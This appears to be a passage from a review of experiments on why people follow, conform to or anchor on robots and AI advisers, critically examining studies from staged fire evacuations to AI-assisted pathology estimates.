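Washburn and colleagues propose two reasons why people in experiments go along with robots, even faulty ones. One is commitment. A person who has agreed to a small request tends to agree to a larger one later, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. Twice as many agreed if they had answered a few questions by telephone three days earlier.

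Washburn and colleagues use cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes don't match, to explain why people who agree to a small request then agree to a larger one. After agreeing once, people come to see the activity more favourably, so they agree again. Here, the small request would be signing up for a robot experiment, and the larger one would be pouring juice on a plant.

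The dormitory results partly support this. Passers-by had made no commitment to either robot, and most individuals refused the plain one. But most let in the robot with the cookies, so people don't need to have signed up for anything before they will help a robot.

Agreeing to take part didn't get all the library's volunteers to do everything they were asked, either. In ten trials not included in the common-room and emergency-door counts above, people followed the robot to all three stops but delivered no packages. Eight of these trials were in the week before final exams.

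None of the experiments compared people who had signed up with people who had not while keeping everything else the same, so none properly tests this explanation. Volunteering could also matter in simpler ways that don't require a change of attitude towards the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's possible explanations for the staged fire include that people knew they were in no real danger, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

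### Narrowed attention

The other proposed reason is selective attention, which means that people who concentrate on one thing can miss something obvious nearby. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted the basketball passes in a video, and only half of them noticed someone in a gorilla suit walk on partway through.

If a robot absorbs attention in the same way, people may follow it because they haven't seen the alternative. According to Washburn and colleagues, only a third of the participants in the staged fire noticed the doorway they had come in by. In that case, most of them knew of only one way out and weren't choosing between a marked exit and a robot with a poor record. This would help explain why the robot's earlier errors didn't matter, since doubting a guide is of little use to someone who sees no other way out.

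The library study tested this idea on a second route. At the last stop, in a computer lab, the robot halted beside an emergency exit. The package belonged in an office several feet away, so participants had to look around for the office. Afterwards, they reported having noticed the emergency door in six of 14 trials when the robot only beeped, and in none of six when it spoke. One group with the speaking robot left their package against the emergency door but did not report noticing the door.

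Participants also rated the speaking robot as communicating more clearly, and Washburn and colleagues infer that a more engaging robot narrows people's attention further. They add that a guide robot in a real evacuation would probably keep people from noticing their surroundings.

The data can't support a claim that strong. If speech had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. The trial numbers also imply that people delivered nothing in eight of these 20 trials, seven of them with the beeping robot. People who weren't looking for an office may have had more attention to spare for the door. The speaking robot also told people where the package should go, which may have narrowed their search regardless of how engaging they found the robot. Nobody walked through the lab without a robot, so it isn't clear that the beeping robot distracted anyone.

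Narrowed attention is still a plausible explanation for why people followed the robot in the fire, where an alarm and the lit-up robot could distract them from an exit sign. The library result adds little support for it.

### The person at the controls

Hidden operators controlled the robots in the staged fire, the dormitories and the library. This Wizard-of-Oz set-up made the robots look more capable than they were. In the library, a tour group once blocked the robot's path, and the operator steered it through the crowd. The participant was impressed by how advanced the robot's software seemed.

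As in the file-renaming study, people who correctly guessed that someone was controlling the robot may have been cooperating with that person. At the dormitories, 23 of the 38 participants who thought someone was controlling the robot spoke to it, compared with 16 of the 49 who thought it was autonomous. But Booth and colleagues found no clear sign that this belief affected whether people let it in. In the library, people were more inclined to think the robot was remote-controlled if it beeped than if it spoke. This is another reason not to attribute the difference in what they noticed to speech alone.

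An operator who knows what the researchers hope to find can also influence the result through small choices, such as how long to wait at a door. A program that behaves the same way every time, like the one that ran the Roomba coach, avoids this problem.

The largest gap in the staged fire experiment was the lack of a group without a robot's guidance. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a later virtual-reality test that includes such a group. A robot shows people around a university building, makes two obvious navigation errors and is still with them when a gunman attacks. For one group, the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off. For the others, it gives a series of bad recommendations and finally tries to lead them towards an exit near the gunman, away from closer exits that other characters are using to escape.

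Before the attack, the robot tells participants that they may go anywhere and leave by any exit they see. This makes it harder to argue that anyone who follows it does so only because they think the experiment requires it. The 2023 paper describes the method but doesn't report how many people followed the robot.

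## Revising an answer after a robot gives its own

A machine can influence people just by giving its own answer to a question they are working on, even when they are free to keep theirs. In experiments of this kind, how much people changed their answers seems to have depended on how unsure they were, their age, and the role the researchers gave the machine.

### Estimating lengths with a partner

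In the length-judging experiment by Zonca and colleagues, two red dots appeared one after the other on a horizontal line, 8 to 16 centimetres apart, each for a fifth of a second. The participant then touched a third point, trying to place it as far from the second dot as the second was from the first. The partner's mark appeared a second or two later, and the participant then gave a final answer. Each person did this 66 times and never learned the right answer.

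The same algorithm produced the partner's answers whether participants thought the partner was a person, a computer or a humanoid robot called iCub. Its length estimates were off by about 10% on average, while participants' estimates were off by about 20%.

| Supposed partner | Mean influence | Influence at the start | Influence at the end | Own accuracy, as rated by participants (1–10) | Partner's accuracy, as rated by participants (1–10) |
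|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Computer | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Human | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 6.2 | 5.5 |

Influence here is the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. People moved about a third of the way towards the robot's mark and about a quarter of the way towards the others. The difference between the robot and the human is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but the difference between the robot and the computer is less certain (p = 0.034).

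The start and end figures come from straight lines fitted to the data. The robot began about 15 percentage points ahead of the human and finished 9 points ahead. The gap narrowed mainly because people came to follow the human more. They also followed the robot slightly less, but that decline could easily be chance. Zonca and colleagues think people arrived with high expectations of robots, and that these expectations mattered less as people saw more of their partner's answers.

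The size of the disagreement on the first trial seems to have been particularly important. Among people whose first estimate was far from their partner's, those paired with the robot followed it much more over the whole experiment than those paired with the human or the computer followed theirs. Among people who began with a small disagreement, the differences between partners were smaller and could have been due to chance. Perhaps a large first disagreement made people doubt themselves when the partner was a robot, but doubt the partner when it was a human or a computer. For each type of partner, though, only about a dozen people began with a large disagreement and about a dozen with a small one, so the experiment needs repeating.

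Participants also met the robot before playing with it. It turned to them, said hello, followed their faces with its gaze and told them they would play a game together. Then it leaned towards a tablet and pointed at the screen. This suggested that the robot could see and aim, but revealed nothing about its accuracy. People in the other groups never met their human or computer partner, and the researchers did not explain how the computer produced its answers. Some of the robot's extra influence may therefore be due to the introduction.

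### Why people relied mostly on themselves

Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed any of the partners more closely. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so a partner with half the participant's error should count four times as much as the participant. The best revision would therefore move about 80% of the way to the partner's answer, though this figure is rough because it assumes that the two sets of errors were unrelated. In this task, greater influence from the robot probably improved accuracy.

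Participants rated themselves slightly above the partner, as the table shows, even though its error was half theirs. They got no feedback, so their only evidence about who was wrong was the distance between the two marks. When the marks were further apart, they tended to trust the partner less and moved a smaller share of the way toward its mark. But because participants made the larger errors, a wide gap was usually due to their own mistake, so they discounted the partner when it could have helped them most.

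The true influence may have been even smaller than measured. Because the final mark had to lie between the other two, an error in placing it could only count as movement towards the partner. This would have affected all three groups about equally, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

Zonca and colleagues also argue that people followed the human for different reasons than they followed the robot and the computer. People who thought better of the robot or computer relative to themselves moved further towards its answer, but their opinion of the human partner had no such link to how far they moved. With the human, they also moved almost as large a share of the way when the marks were far apart as when they were close. The researchers suggest that social norms influenced participants, who believed that the partner would see their final answers. They might have moved a little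 out of politeness.

This is plausible, but people followed the human least, so any politeness had a modest effect. They also rated the partner only after the task, so someone who had followed the robot a lot may have concluded from having done so that it was accurate.

### Three robots and an easy question

In Asch's experiments on group pressure, a participant heard several other people say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, then answered the same question. The right answer was obvious, but the others were working for Asch, and in 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them in 32% of those rounds, although a quarter of participants never did.

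In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the test with three Nao robots, the small humanoid model that coached some participants in the radar experiment. The robots, each with its own voice and eye colour, sat round a table with the participant and answered aloud first. After answering, a robot occasionally looked at the participant for a second and a half.

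Of 60 adults, 20 did the test alone, 20 with three people who were in on the experiment, and 20 with the robots. The adults with human companions made more mistakes than those who were alone, but only in the rounds where the companions were wrong. The robots had no detectable effect. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a slight effect, but an effect as large as that of the human companions is very unlikely.

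The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots were less accurate in the rounds where the robots were wrong (p = 0.002). They were no less accurate in the other rounds, so the robots were not simply distracting them.

### What the 74% measures

In the paper on children, when the robots were wrong and a child was wrong too, the child gave the same answer as the robots 74% of the time. The equivalent figure for adults with human companions was 83%. Press accounts often quote the 74% figure but disagree about what it means. Smithsonian magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* describes it correctly, as a share of the children's own wrong answers. In Science News, Bower instead wrote that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' wrong answers.

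The two readings give very different results. According to Smithsonian magazine, children were right 87% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the robots. If those figures refer to the rounds in which the robots were wrong, the children made mistakes in 25% of those rounds and repeated the robots' wrong answer in about 18% (74% of 25%), rather than the 74% implied by the other reading.

Even that overstates the robots' influence, because children who worked alone also made mistakes. The drop from 87% to 75% amounts to about one and a half extra mistakes per child over 12 rounds. The 74% match is still good evidence that the robots caused some of these, because each round had two wrong lines and a child who guessed between them would have matched the robots only half the time.

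The experiment does not show whether children conform to robots more than to other children. Vollmer and colleagues left out a group with human companions because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* mentions an earlier line test in which 42% of 6- to 8-year-olds conformed to three classmates. That figure seems to be a share of children rather than of answers, so it can't be compared with the robot figures.

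It is also unclear whether the children believed the robots. The same article describes an experiment in which 4-year-olds conformed more when they answered aloud than when they pointed in private. In another, children repeated adults' wrong answers about which line was longest, but relied on what they saw when they had to pick a line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. Children at a table with three robots and an adult experimenter may likewise have said what seemed expected of them. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenter may have given the robots authority.

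### Age and uncertainty

Vollmer and colleagues see the adults' resistance as evidence against Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's theory that everyone automatically treats computers as social beings. For example, Nass and others found that people reviewed a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the review than when a different one did. If social responses to computers were always automatic, the adults should have felt some pressure from the robots too.

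Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, gave The Verge the simpler explanation that the robots were "too small, too toylike" to influence adults, in remarks quoted by Smithsonian magazine. Adults said afterwards that they thought the robots were malfunctioning or not advanced enough to answer correctly. Larger or more capable-looking robots might therefore have had more effect. Belpaeme's statement that "adults do not conform to what the robots are saying", in the University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions*, is therefore too general.

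Uncertainty is another possible explanation. The adults in Zonca and colleagues' experiment did follow a robot, but they had to judge the distance between two dots that had already vanished. The lines in the Asch test stayed in view and differed noticeably. Zonca and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people typically conform to robots only when they are unsure what to do.

But the two tasks also recorded influence differently. In the length task, people could move their answer slightly towards the robot's, whereas in the line test they had to choose one of three lines. A weak influence that would have shifted a mark by a centimetre might not have changed which line they chose. Uncertainty may also not be enough to make adults conform. Vollmer and colleagues describe an earlier study with four Nao robots in which adults resisted even when the right answer was ambiguous.

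The evidence on age is also mixed. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, write that children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies but not in all. They tested twenty-two secondary school students, an age group in between, who worked on a geometry problem with a robot that proposed a wrong solution to the last part. All of the students had already produced evidence that pointed to the right solution.

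Most of the students who accepted the robot's wrong solution did so after it gave reasons. Three accepted it as soon as the robot disagreed with them, another 11 accepted it after the robot argued its case, and eight never did. Accepting the wrong solution was overreliance, but no students worked without the robot, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have made a mistake on their own.

### Pepper as helper and as experimenter

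Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto tested whether a robot's role affects how persuasive it is. Their paper, *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, distinguishes formal authority, which comes from a role, from real authority, which comes from control over rewards and penalties.

The 32 participants did attention and memory tasks with Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. In one task, which Hopkin describes in *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, they listened to a series of directions and had to work out where on a grid the directions led. They made a first guess, heard Pepper's answer and then gave a final answer.

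For half the participants, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. For the others, Pepper was the experimenter. It called each one in, asked them to sit down and was alone with them in the room. According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, participants did three tasks twice. Pepper offered money for correct answers the first time and threatened to deduct money for wrong ones the second time.

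Saunderson and Nejat expected Pepper to be more persuasive when it was in charge, as people usually are, but found the opposite. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that Pepper was "around 60 percent persuasive" with both men and women when it acted as a helper. When it acted as the experimenter, the figures were around 25% with men and 45% with women. It's unclear whether these are shares of people or of answers, but the article says most people in the experimenter group had changed answers on Pepper's advice by the end, which suggests answers.

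Saunderson's main explanation is that an authority has to seem legitimate. People need to feel that they share its goals and can trust it to achieve them, and most participants had no history with a robot. This would fit the radar experiment, where people obeyed a human coach for much longer than they obeyed a robot. But most participants in the file-renaming study considered a robot a legitimate authority.

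Another explanation is discomfort. Saunderson, who watched by camera as people came in and looked around for a human, says most were visibly uneasy for up to two minutes. Participants called the robot in charge "inhuman" and "creepy", according to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*. Saunderson also suggests that men felt their autonomy or status was under threat, but he calls this speculative. With 16 people in each role, the difference between men and women may be based on about eight men and eight women per role.

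The design leaves open a third possibility, that Saunderson's presence influenced people's answers. When Pepper was the helper, he was in the room and asked for its opinion after each guess. This may have signalled that the robot's opinion was worth hearing, and some people may also have been reluctant to dismiss his robot in front of him. To separate Pepper's role from his presence, he would have had to sit in on both kinds of session.

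### A chatbot that changes its mind

A machine can also influence people by appearing to be in the same position as they are. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan chat by text with an AI agent that tried to persuade them to eat more regular or better-balanced meals. For three-quarters of them, a second agent, Yuu, joined as another target of the persuasion. Yuu expressed scepticism at first. In two of the groups it agreed in the third of five turns, and in another it never did.

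People said they accepted the argument much more in the third turn than in the second if Yuu became convinced at that point, but not if Yuu remained unconvinced. Sasaki and Inaba interpret this as conformity.

Part of the jump was probably a recovery, however, because in the first two turns, while Yuu was still objecting, people accepted the argument less than those who had no companion. The researchers had also trained everyone beforehand to judge whether an agent had been persuaded, which may have made Yuu's change of mind unusually noticeable. Yuu gave people reasons to agree as well as an example to follow. It might say, for instance, that small changes made the task feel more manageable.

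Before the chat, people rated how they ate on a five-point scale, and afterwards they rated how they would like to eat. The main measure was the difference between the two ratings. Two of the groups had first chatted with Yuu about another habit, such as sleep or exercise. Of these two, the group in which Yuu later came to agree had a difference 0.63 points larger than the group in which it did not.

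But that doesn't show that a persuaded companion makes persuasion more effective than having no companion. The group without Yuu changed 0.36 points more than the group in which Yuu stayed sceptical, so a persuaded Yuu, even after a friendly chat, added only about 0.27 points compared with no companion, which was not statistically significant. Without the friendly chat, people with a persuaded Yuu changed slightly less than people with no companion. The results more firmly support the conclusion that a sceptical companion made the persuasion less effective.

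The friendly chat did help when Yuu came to agree, adding 0.43 points. Sasaki and Inaba suggest that participants had grown to like or trust Yuu. But the chat also spent five turns on one of the participant's weaker habits, which may have made them want to improve regardless of how they felt about Yuu.

All of these results are self-reports collected immediately after the conversation, and such reports can exaggerate a machine's influence. In *Who will you imitate?*, children who had played a game with a Nao robot said they had copied it more than the video showed. Sasaki and Inaba did not check later whether anyone's meals changed.

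## Anchoring in decisions made with an AI helper

In Zonca and colleagues' experiment, people marked their own answer before they saw the machine's, but decision software often shows its recommendation together with the case, so users have no answer of their own to revise. Some researchers think the recommendation then works as an anchor. Others think "anchoring" is the wrong word because users are taking advice from a source they have reason to trust.

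### A formula for biased updating

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, start from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass or fail a course, and has both the student's record and an AI's prediction. A rational person would combine what she believed beforehand with what the record suggests and what the AI's prediction suggests. Rastogi and colleagues give each of these an exponent to represent bias:

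P(Y | D, M) ∝ P(D | Y)^α × P(M | Y)^β × P(Y)^γ

Y is the answer (pass or fail), D is the record and M is the AI's output. The left side is her belief in Y after seeing both, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(Y) is her belief beforehand. P(D | Y) is how probable she thinks such a record would be if Y were true, and P(M | Y) is the same for the AI's output. If α, β and γ all equal 1, she follows Bayes' theorem. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring on the AI as a β above 1, and confirmation bias (clinging to one's earlier belief) as a γ above 1.

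For example, suppose a pass and a fail seemed equally likely at first, and the record favours a pass by 3 to 1. The AI, which is right 70% of the time, predicts a fail, and its prediction favours a fail by 7 to 3. With β = 1, the odds of a pass are 3 × 3/7, or about 1.3 to 1, so she should predict a pass. With β = 2, the odds are 3 × (3/7)², or about 0.55 to 1, so she follows the AI and predicts a fail.

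But an unbiased person would also accept the AI's prediction of a fail if she believed that the AI was right 85% of the time. The prediction would then favour a fail by 85 to 15, and the odds of a pass would be about 0.53 to 1. We can't tell from her decision alone whether she gave a mediocre source too much weight or gave the right weight to a source she thought was good.

The formula also doesn't capture anchoring in the strict sense. A number spun on a wheel of fortune is equally likely whichever answer is true, so it multiplies the odds by 1. Since 1 to any power is still 1, the number would have no effect in the formula however large β was.

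### Eight reversed predictions

For their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and the parents' jobs, and predicted whether the student would pass. They began with 15 practice cases, and after each one they saw the right answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and picked practice cases for which this was true, but the AI was 66.5% accurate on the larger set that the test cases came from.

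Participants then judged 36 new cases with the AI's prediction in view. The researchers secretly reversed the AI's correct prediction in eight of these, choosing cases of medium difficulty so that participants would know enough to spot the error. After the reversals, the AI appeared to be right in only 58% of the cases.

Each participant completed four blocks of nine cases, one each at 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per case, in random order. Every block contained two reversed predictions. Nobody could move on until the time was up.

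People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Rastogi and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that anchoring weakened. If anchoring is insufficient adjustment, as Tversky and Kahneman thought, more time should let people adjust further.

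### Extra time when the AI is unsure

If time helps people catch the AI's mistakes but is in short supply, it should go to the cases where a mistake is most likely. Rastogi and colleagues break down the accuracy of a person who works with an AI like this:

accuracy = P(agree | AI right) × P(AI right) + P(disagree | AI wrong) × P(AI wrong)

They assume that extra time makes people's decisions more accurate when the AI's confidence is low and less accurate when it is high. On that assumption, people should get as much time as possible for the low-confidence cases and as little as possible for the rest.

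The researchers tested this policy on 479 people. This time they reversed none of the AI's predictions, but they withheld three of the ten facts from it, including how many hours the student studied, so participants had information that it lacked. They again told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. Of the 40 test cases, it was right in 60% and had low confidence in half.

| Group | Time per case | Accuracy in all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
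|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 25 s | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| With AI, constant time | 18 s | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| With AI, random time | 10 or 25 s | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| With AI, time set by its confidence | 25 s if low, 10 s if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and people saw whether confidence was high or low | 25 s if low, 10 s if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall, nobody gained from having the AI. Even the best of the assisted groups only matched the people who worked alone.

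Rastogi and colleagues infer anchoring from two comparisons with the people who worked alone. Those people didn't see the AI's predictions but gave the same answer as the AI in 62.3% of cases. People who saw the predictions agreed with them much more often, and did worse when the AI was wrong. Most of them had less time than the people who worked alone, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But in the low-confidence cases, one group that saw the predictions had the same 25 seconds as the people who worked alone, and it was still 24 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

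This is good evidence that the AI influenced people, but poor evidence that more time reduces anchoring. On the AI's low-confidence mistakes, people with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time and people with 18 seconds 36.4%, although the trend in the first experiment would predict a gap of about seven points. In the high-confidence cases, people with only 10 seconds agreed with the AI slightly less than the other groups did, but they should have agreed more if time reduces anchoring. The researchers suspect that these people distrusted the AI because they got extra time only for its weakest predictions.

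The group that also saw the AI's confidence caught more of the AI's low-confidence mistakes. But Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that the special time limits may have contributed nothing to this improvement, because no group saw the confidence without them.

### Collins's objection

Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, accepts that the AI influenced people but denies that this was anchoring or a bias. Unlike people who saw the wheel of fortune, these participants had heard that the AI was right 85% of the time and had seen it perform that well. Nobody told them that its accuracy would then fall, or that the researchers would reverse some of its predictions in the first experiment. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information that the researchers designed to mislead them.

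He suggests treating the 85% as a prior, an initial belief that people revise as evidence comes in. If one of his children told him that a coin was normal and then flipped two heads, he would barely doubt the coin. Similarly, someone with good reason to believe that an AI is accurate should not abandon that belief after a few odd predictions.

He also thinks that lower accuracy on cases where the AI was mistaken is the wrong test. To do as well on those cases as people working alone, participants would have had to ignore the AI completely each time it was wrong, without knowing when that was. Information can make a particular decision worse even when using it was sensible, as when someone cancels a picnic because of a usually reliable forecast and the sun then comes out.

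The AI's correct predictions also helped people. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that people working without the AI were right in about 70% of the cases it got right and about half of those it got wrong. Since people with the AI had almost the same overall accuracy, they must have gained about as much from its correct predictions as they lost from its mistakes. Collins observes that whenever a group followed fewer of the wrong predictions, it also followed fewer of the right ones.

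He finds the evidence on time weak even in the first experiment. Rastogi and colleagues report a single statistical test, in which disagreement with the reversed predictions rose by about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval (0.1 to 1.8) that barely excludes zero. They did not publicly commit to a method of analysis beforehand, do not explain why they chose this one and did not publish the data, so nobody can check whether another reasonable method would give the same result.

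Collins also suspects an error in the chart, because a 10% disagreement rate for the unaltered predictions seems too low. Seven of those 28 predictions were wrong. If the 10% figure is correct, people accepted more than half of these mistakes, even if they never rejected a correct prediction, which is unlikely.

Disagreement can't show how people reached their answers, either. They may have started from the AI's answer and adjusted away from it, as anchoring theory implies, or they may have accepted it by default unless they saw a clear reason not to. Collins regards these as different processes, but both would produce the same data.

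Finally, he claims more broadly that people usually give algorithms too little weight. He reanalyses an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and others in which some participants could change ten of an algorithm's forecasts. Among those who chose to use the algorithm, the changes made the forecasts worse on average. He also cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. That could happen because people overrule a good AI or because they follow a bad one, so the review doesn't show which mistake is more common.

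### What would settle it

Rastogi and colleagues could best reply that trust in the AI can't explain the effect of time. Participants had all heard the same claim about its accuracy, yet the same people accepted more of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds than when they had 25. The researchers had picked those cases because participants knew enough to get them right. They also defend the false impression of accuracy as realistic, since an AI that does well in testing may do worse on a different kind of case.

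But a sensible person should also rely on advice more when she is rushed. With 10 seconds to read ten facts, she learns less from the record, so her own view deserves less weight. In the formula, the record's contribution to the odds shrinks while β stays at 1. Rastogi and colleagues describe insufficient adjustment as a rational trade-off between time and accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a bias.

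A stronger argument for bias might be that people count the same evidence twice. The formula treats the record and the AI's prediction as independent, but the AI based its prediction on that record. If it predicts a fail because of a student's absences, someone who has already taken the absences into account should give the prediction less weight than its accuracy suggests. Neither experiment measured whether people made this adjustment.

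It also isn't clear how often people should have agreed with the AI. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed standard and lists several in use. Under one, people rely too much on a system if they accept its suggestions more often than it is right. People in the second experiment did this, agreeing with 84% to 88% of the high-confidence predictions when only 70% of those were right. But this is a poor standard, because someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time should bet on heads every time. Under another standard, people rely too much if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. People in the first experiment accepted far fewer wrong ones, agreeing with about 90% of the unaltered predictions and at most 52% of the reversed ones.

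A better experiment would tell one group, truthfully, that a coin flip had produced each prediction. These people would have no reason to use the predictions, so if their answers still matched them more often than the answers of people who saw none, that would be anchoring in the strict sense. Other groups would see predictions they knew to be right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers could then check whether agreement rose as much as it should, given how accurate people were without the predictions. Hütter and Fiedler's comparison of advice with arbitrary anchors did something similar for numerical estimates.

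### Pathologists against the clock

The same ambiguity affects research on experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimates in view. In each round, they had 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

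The researchers then predicted each assisted estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's figure. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. A related measure of reliance also rose under time pressure, an increase that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.017). These results are stronger evidence than Rastogi and colleagues' that rushed people rely more on an AI.

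Rosbach and colleagues call this pull towards the AI's advice anchoring, but they also write that moving about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational. By that standard, the pathologists gave the AI slightly too little weight. With the AI, their average error also fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they did.

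The AI did some harm as well. Laboratories need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample before running a certain kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, the AI was on the wrong side of that threshold and the expert moved from the correct side to the wrong one. In 29 others, the AI was right and the expert moved to the correct side.

The weights probably exaggerate the AI's influence. The AI's figure and an expert's fresh estimate both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image, so they would tend to agree even if the expert ignored the AI. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without help. However, Rosbach and colleagues found a weaker pull towards the AI's figure when the AI was less accurate, so the shared dependence on the number of cells is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

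### A teammate with its own dial

Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, studied anchoring in a search that people shared with an AI. The screen showed two dials with 24 positions each, which made 576 combinations. Each combination had a value, like the height of a point on a hidden map of hills, which people could discover only by trying it. Neighbouring combinations had similar values, but some maps had four peaks, so a person could easily settle on one of the lower ones. The difficulty was knowing when to stop searching. People earned a larger bonus for a better final combination.

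The researchers analysed data from 397 people. Each person did two searches alone and then two with the AI, which took over the right-hand dial. After each move by the person, the AI compared its dial's current position with a new one and chose between them. It was more likely to choose the worse position early on than later, so that it could explore.

For half of the participants, a message above the dials gave the highest value on the map. This anchor came from the task, not from the AI, and it was true and useful. The range of values changed from map to map, so a participant who had found 60 points without seeing the message couldn't tell whether much better combinations existed. A person who knows the maximum should use it to decide when to stop, so responding to it is not a sign of bias. The experiment therefore can't show that an AI teammate anchors people.

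Gurney and colleagues also varied whether the same outcomes were framed as gains or as losses. Half of the participants collected points, while the other half saw negative numbers and tried to lose as few points as possible.

People tried about 30 combinations over two searches with the AI, compared with 43 on their own. Their score for each search was the value they found divided by the map's average. Their total score over both searches was lower with the AI, at 3.61, than on their own, at 3.72.

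| Group | Drop in combinations tried with the AI | Drop in score with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 6.1 | 0.03 |
| Losses | 20.0 | 0.19 |
| Knew the highest value | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| Did not know it | 19.1 | 0.09 |

Framing and the anchor each changed the drop in effort by about 13 combinations, in opposite directions. People who faced losses cut back more, while people who knew the highest value cut back less. Only framing had a clear effect on the drop in score. (One sentence in the paper has the loss group doing better than the gain group, but the averages and the discussion show the reverse.)

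Part of both effects may come from how people searched on their own. In a companion paper, Gurney and colleagues found that people who faced losses had tried more combinations when alone, and that people who knew the highest value (the anchor) had tried fewer. People in the loss group therefore had more room to reduce their search, and those in the anchor group had less.

The researchers suggest that people in the loss group put too much faith in the AI. Boredom probably doesn't explain why people tried fewer combinations, because the number of attempts dropped by five when the AI joined and by less than two from one search to the next before and after that. But trying fewer combinations may have been reasonable, since the AI compared two positions of its own dial after every move. The AI also controlled a dial that people might have preferred to leave alone, which could have lowered their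 scores regardless of how much they trusted the AI. Nobody did all four searches alone, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Gurney and colleagues propose that AI helpers should account for people's biases. They hope a program could learn from records of such searches to distinguish biased from unbiased behaviour. A helper might then, for example, encourage someone who is avoiding losses to keep looking. They did not build or test such a helper. It would have to recognise when stopping early is a mistake, because someone who knows the highest value and has found it is right to stop.

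### Answering before the AI does

Researchers can also distinguish anchoring from sensible advice-taking by varying whether people see an AI's answer before or after forming their own. People who treat the AI's answer purely as evidence should reach the same conclusion in either order. If the order changes their conclusion, they are probably giving too much weight to whichever answer came first, which could be their own.

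One proposed remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) assumes in its model of AI use that a recommendation anchors users only if they see it before making their own judgment. That assumption is probably too strong, because Schultze and colleagues' participants moved towards useless advice even after giving their own estimates.

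Answering first may nevertheless weaken an anchor's pull. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 312 people saw an anchor either before or after the relevant information. The researchers divided the distance between a person's estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower figure means a stronger pull. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. With an anchor of 20 and a true value of 100, these figures would correspond to estimates of about 61 and 74. The experiment concerned anchors in general rather than AI advice. The paper's reported effect size (0.52) is also smaller than its averages imply (about 0.8), so the exact figures need checking.

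When people answer first, researchers can also measure their initial confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis, run after the researchers had seen the data, of 206 trials in which 27 people had given a different answer from the AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after adjusting for whether either answer was right. For example, someone who switched half of the time at one level of confidence would switch about 37% of the time at the next. People who weigh advice sensibly would behave this way.

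It is less clear that showing people the evidence before the AI's answer teaches them to judge better on their own. In an experiment in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 American adults practised judging health claims. One group used an AI that gave its answer first, another used an AI that showed the evidence first, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without the AI. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first, and may have done slightly worse (p = 0.052). The AI's answers were always correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether seeing the evidence first protects people from wrong ones. The groups also differed in other ways, such as how much feedback they got.

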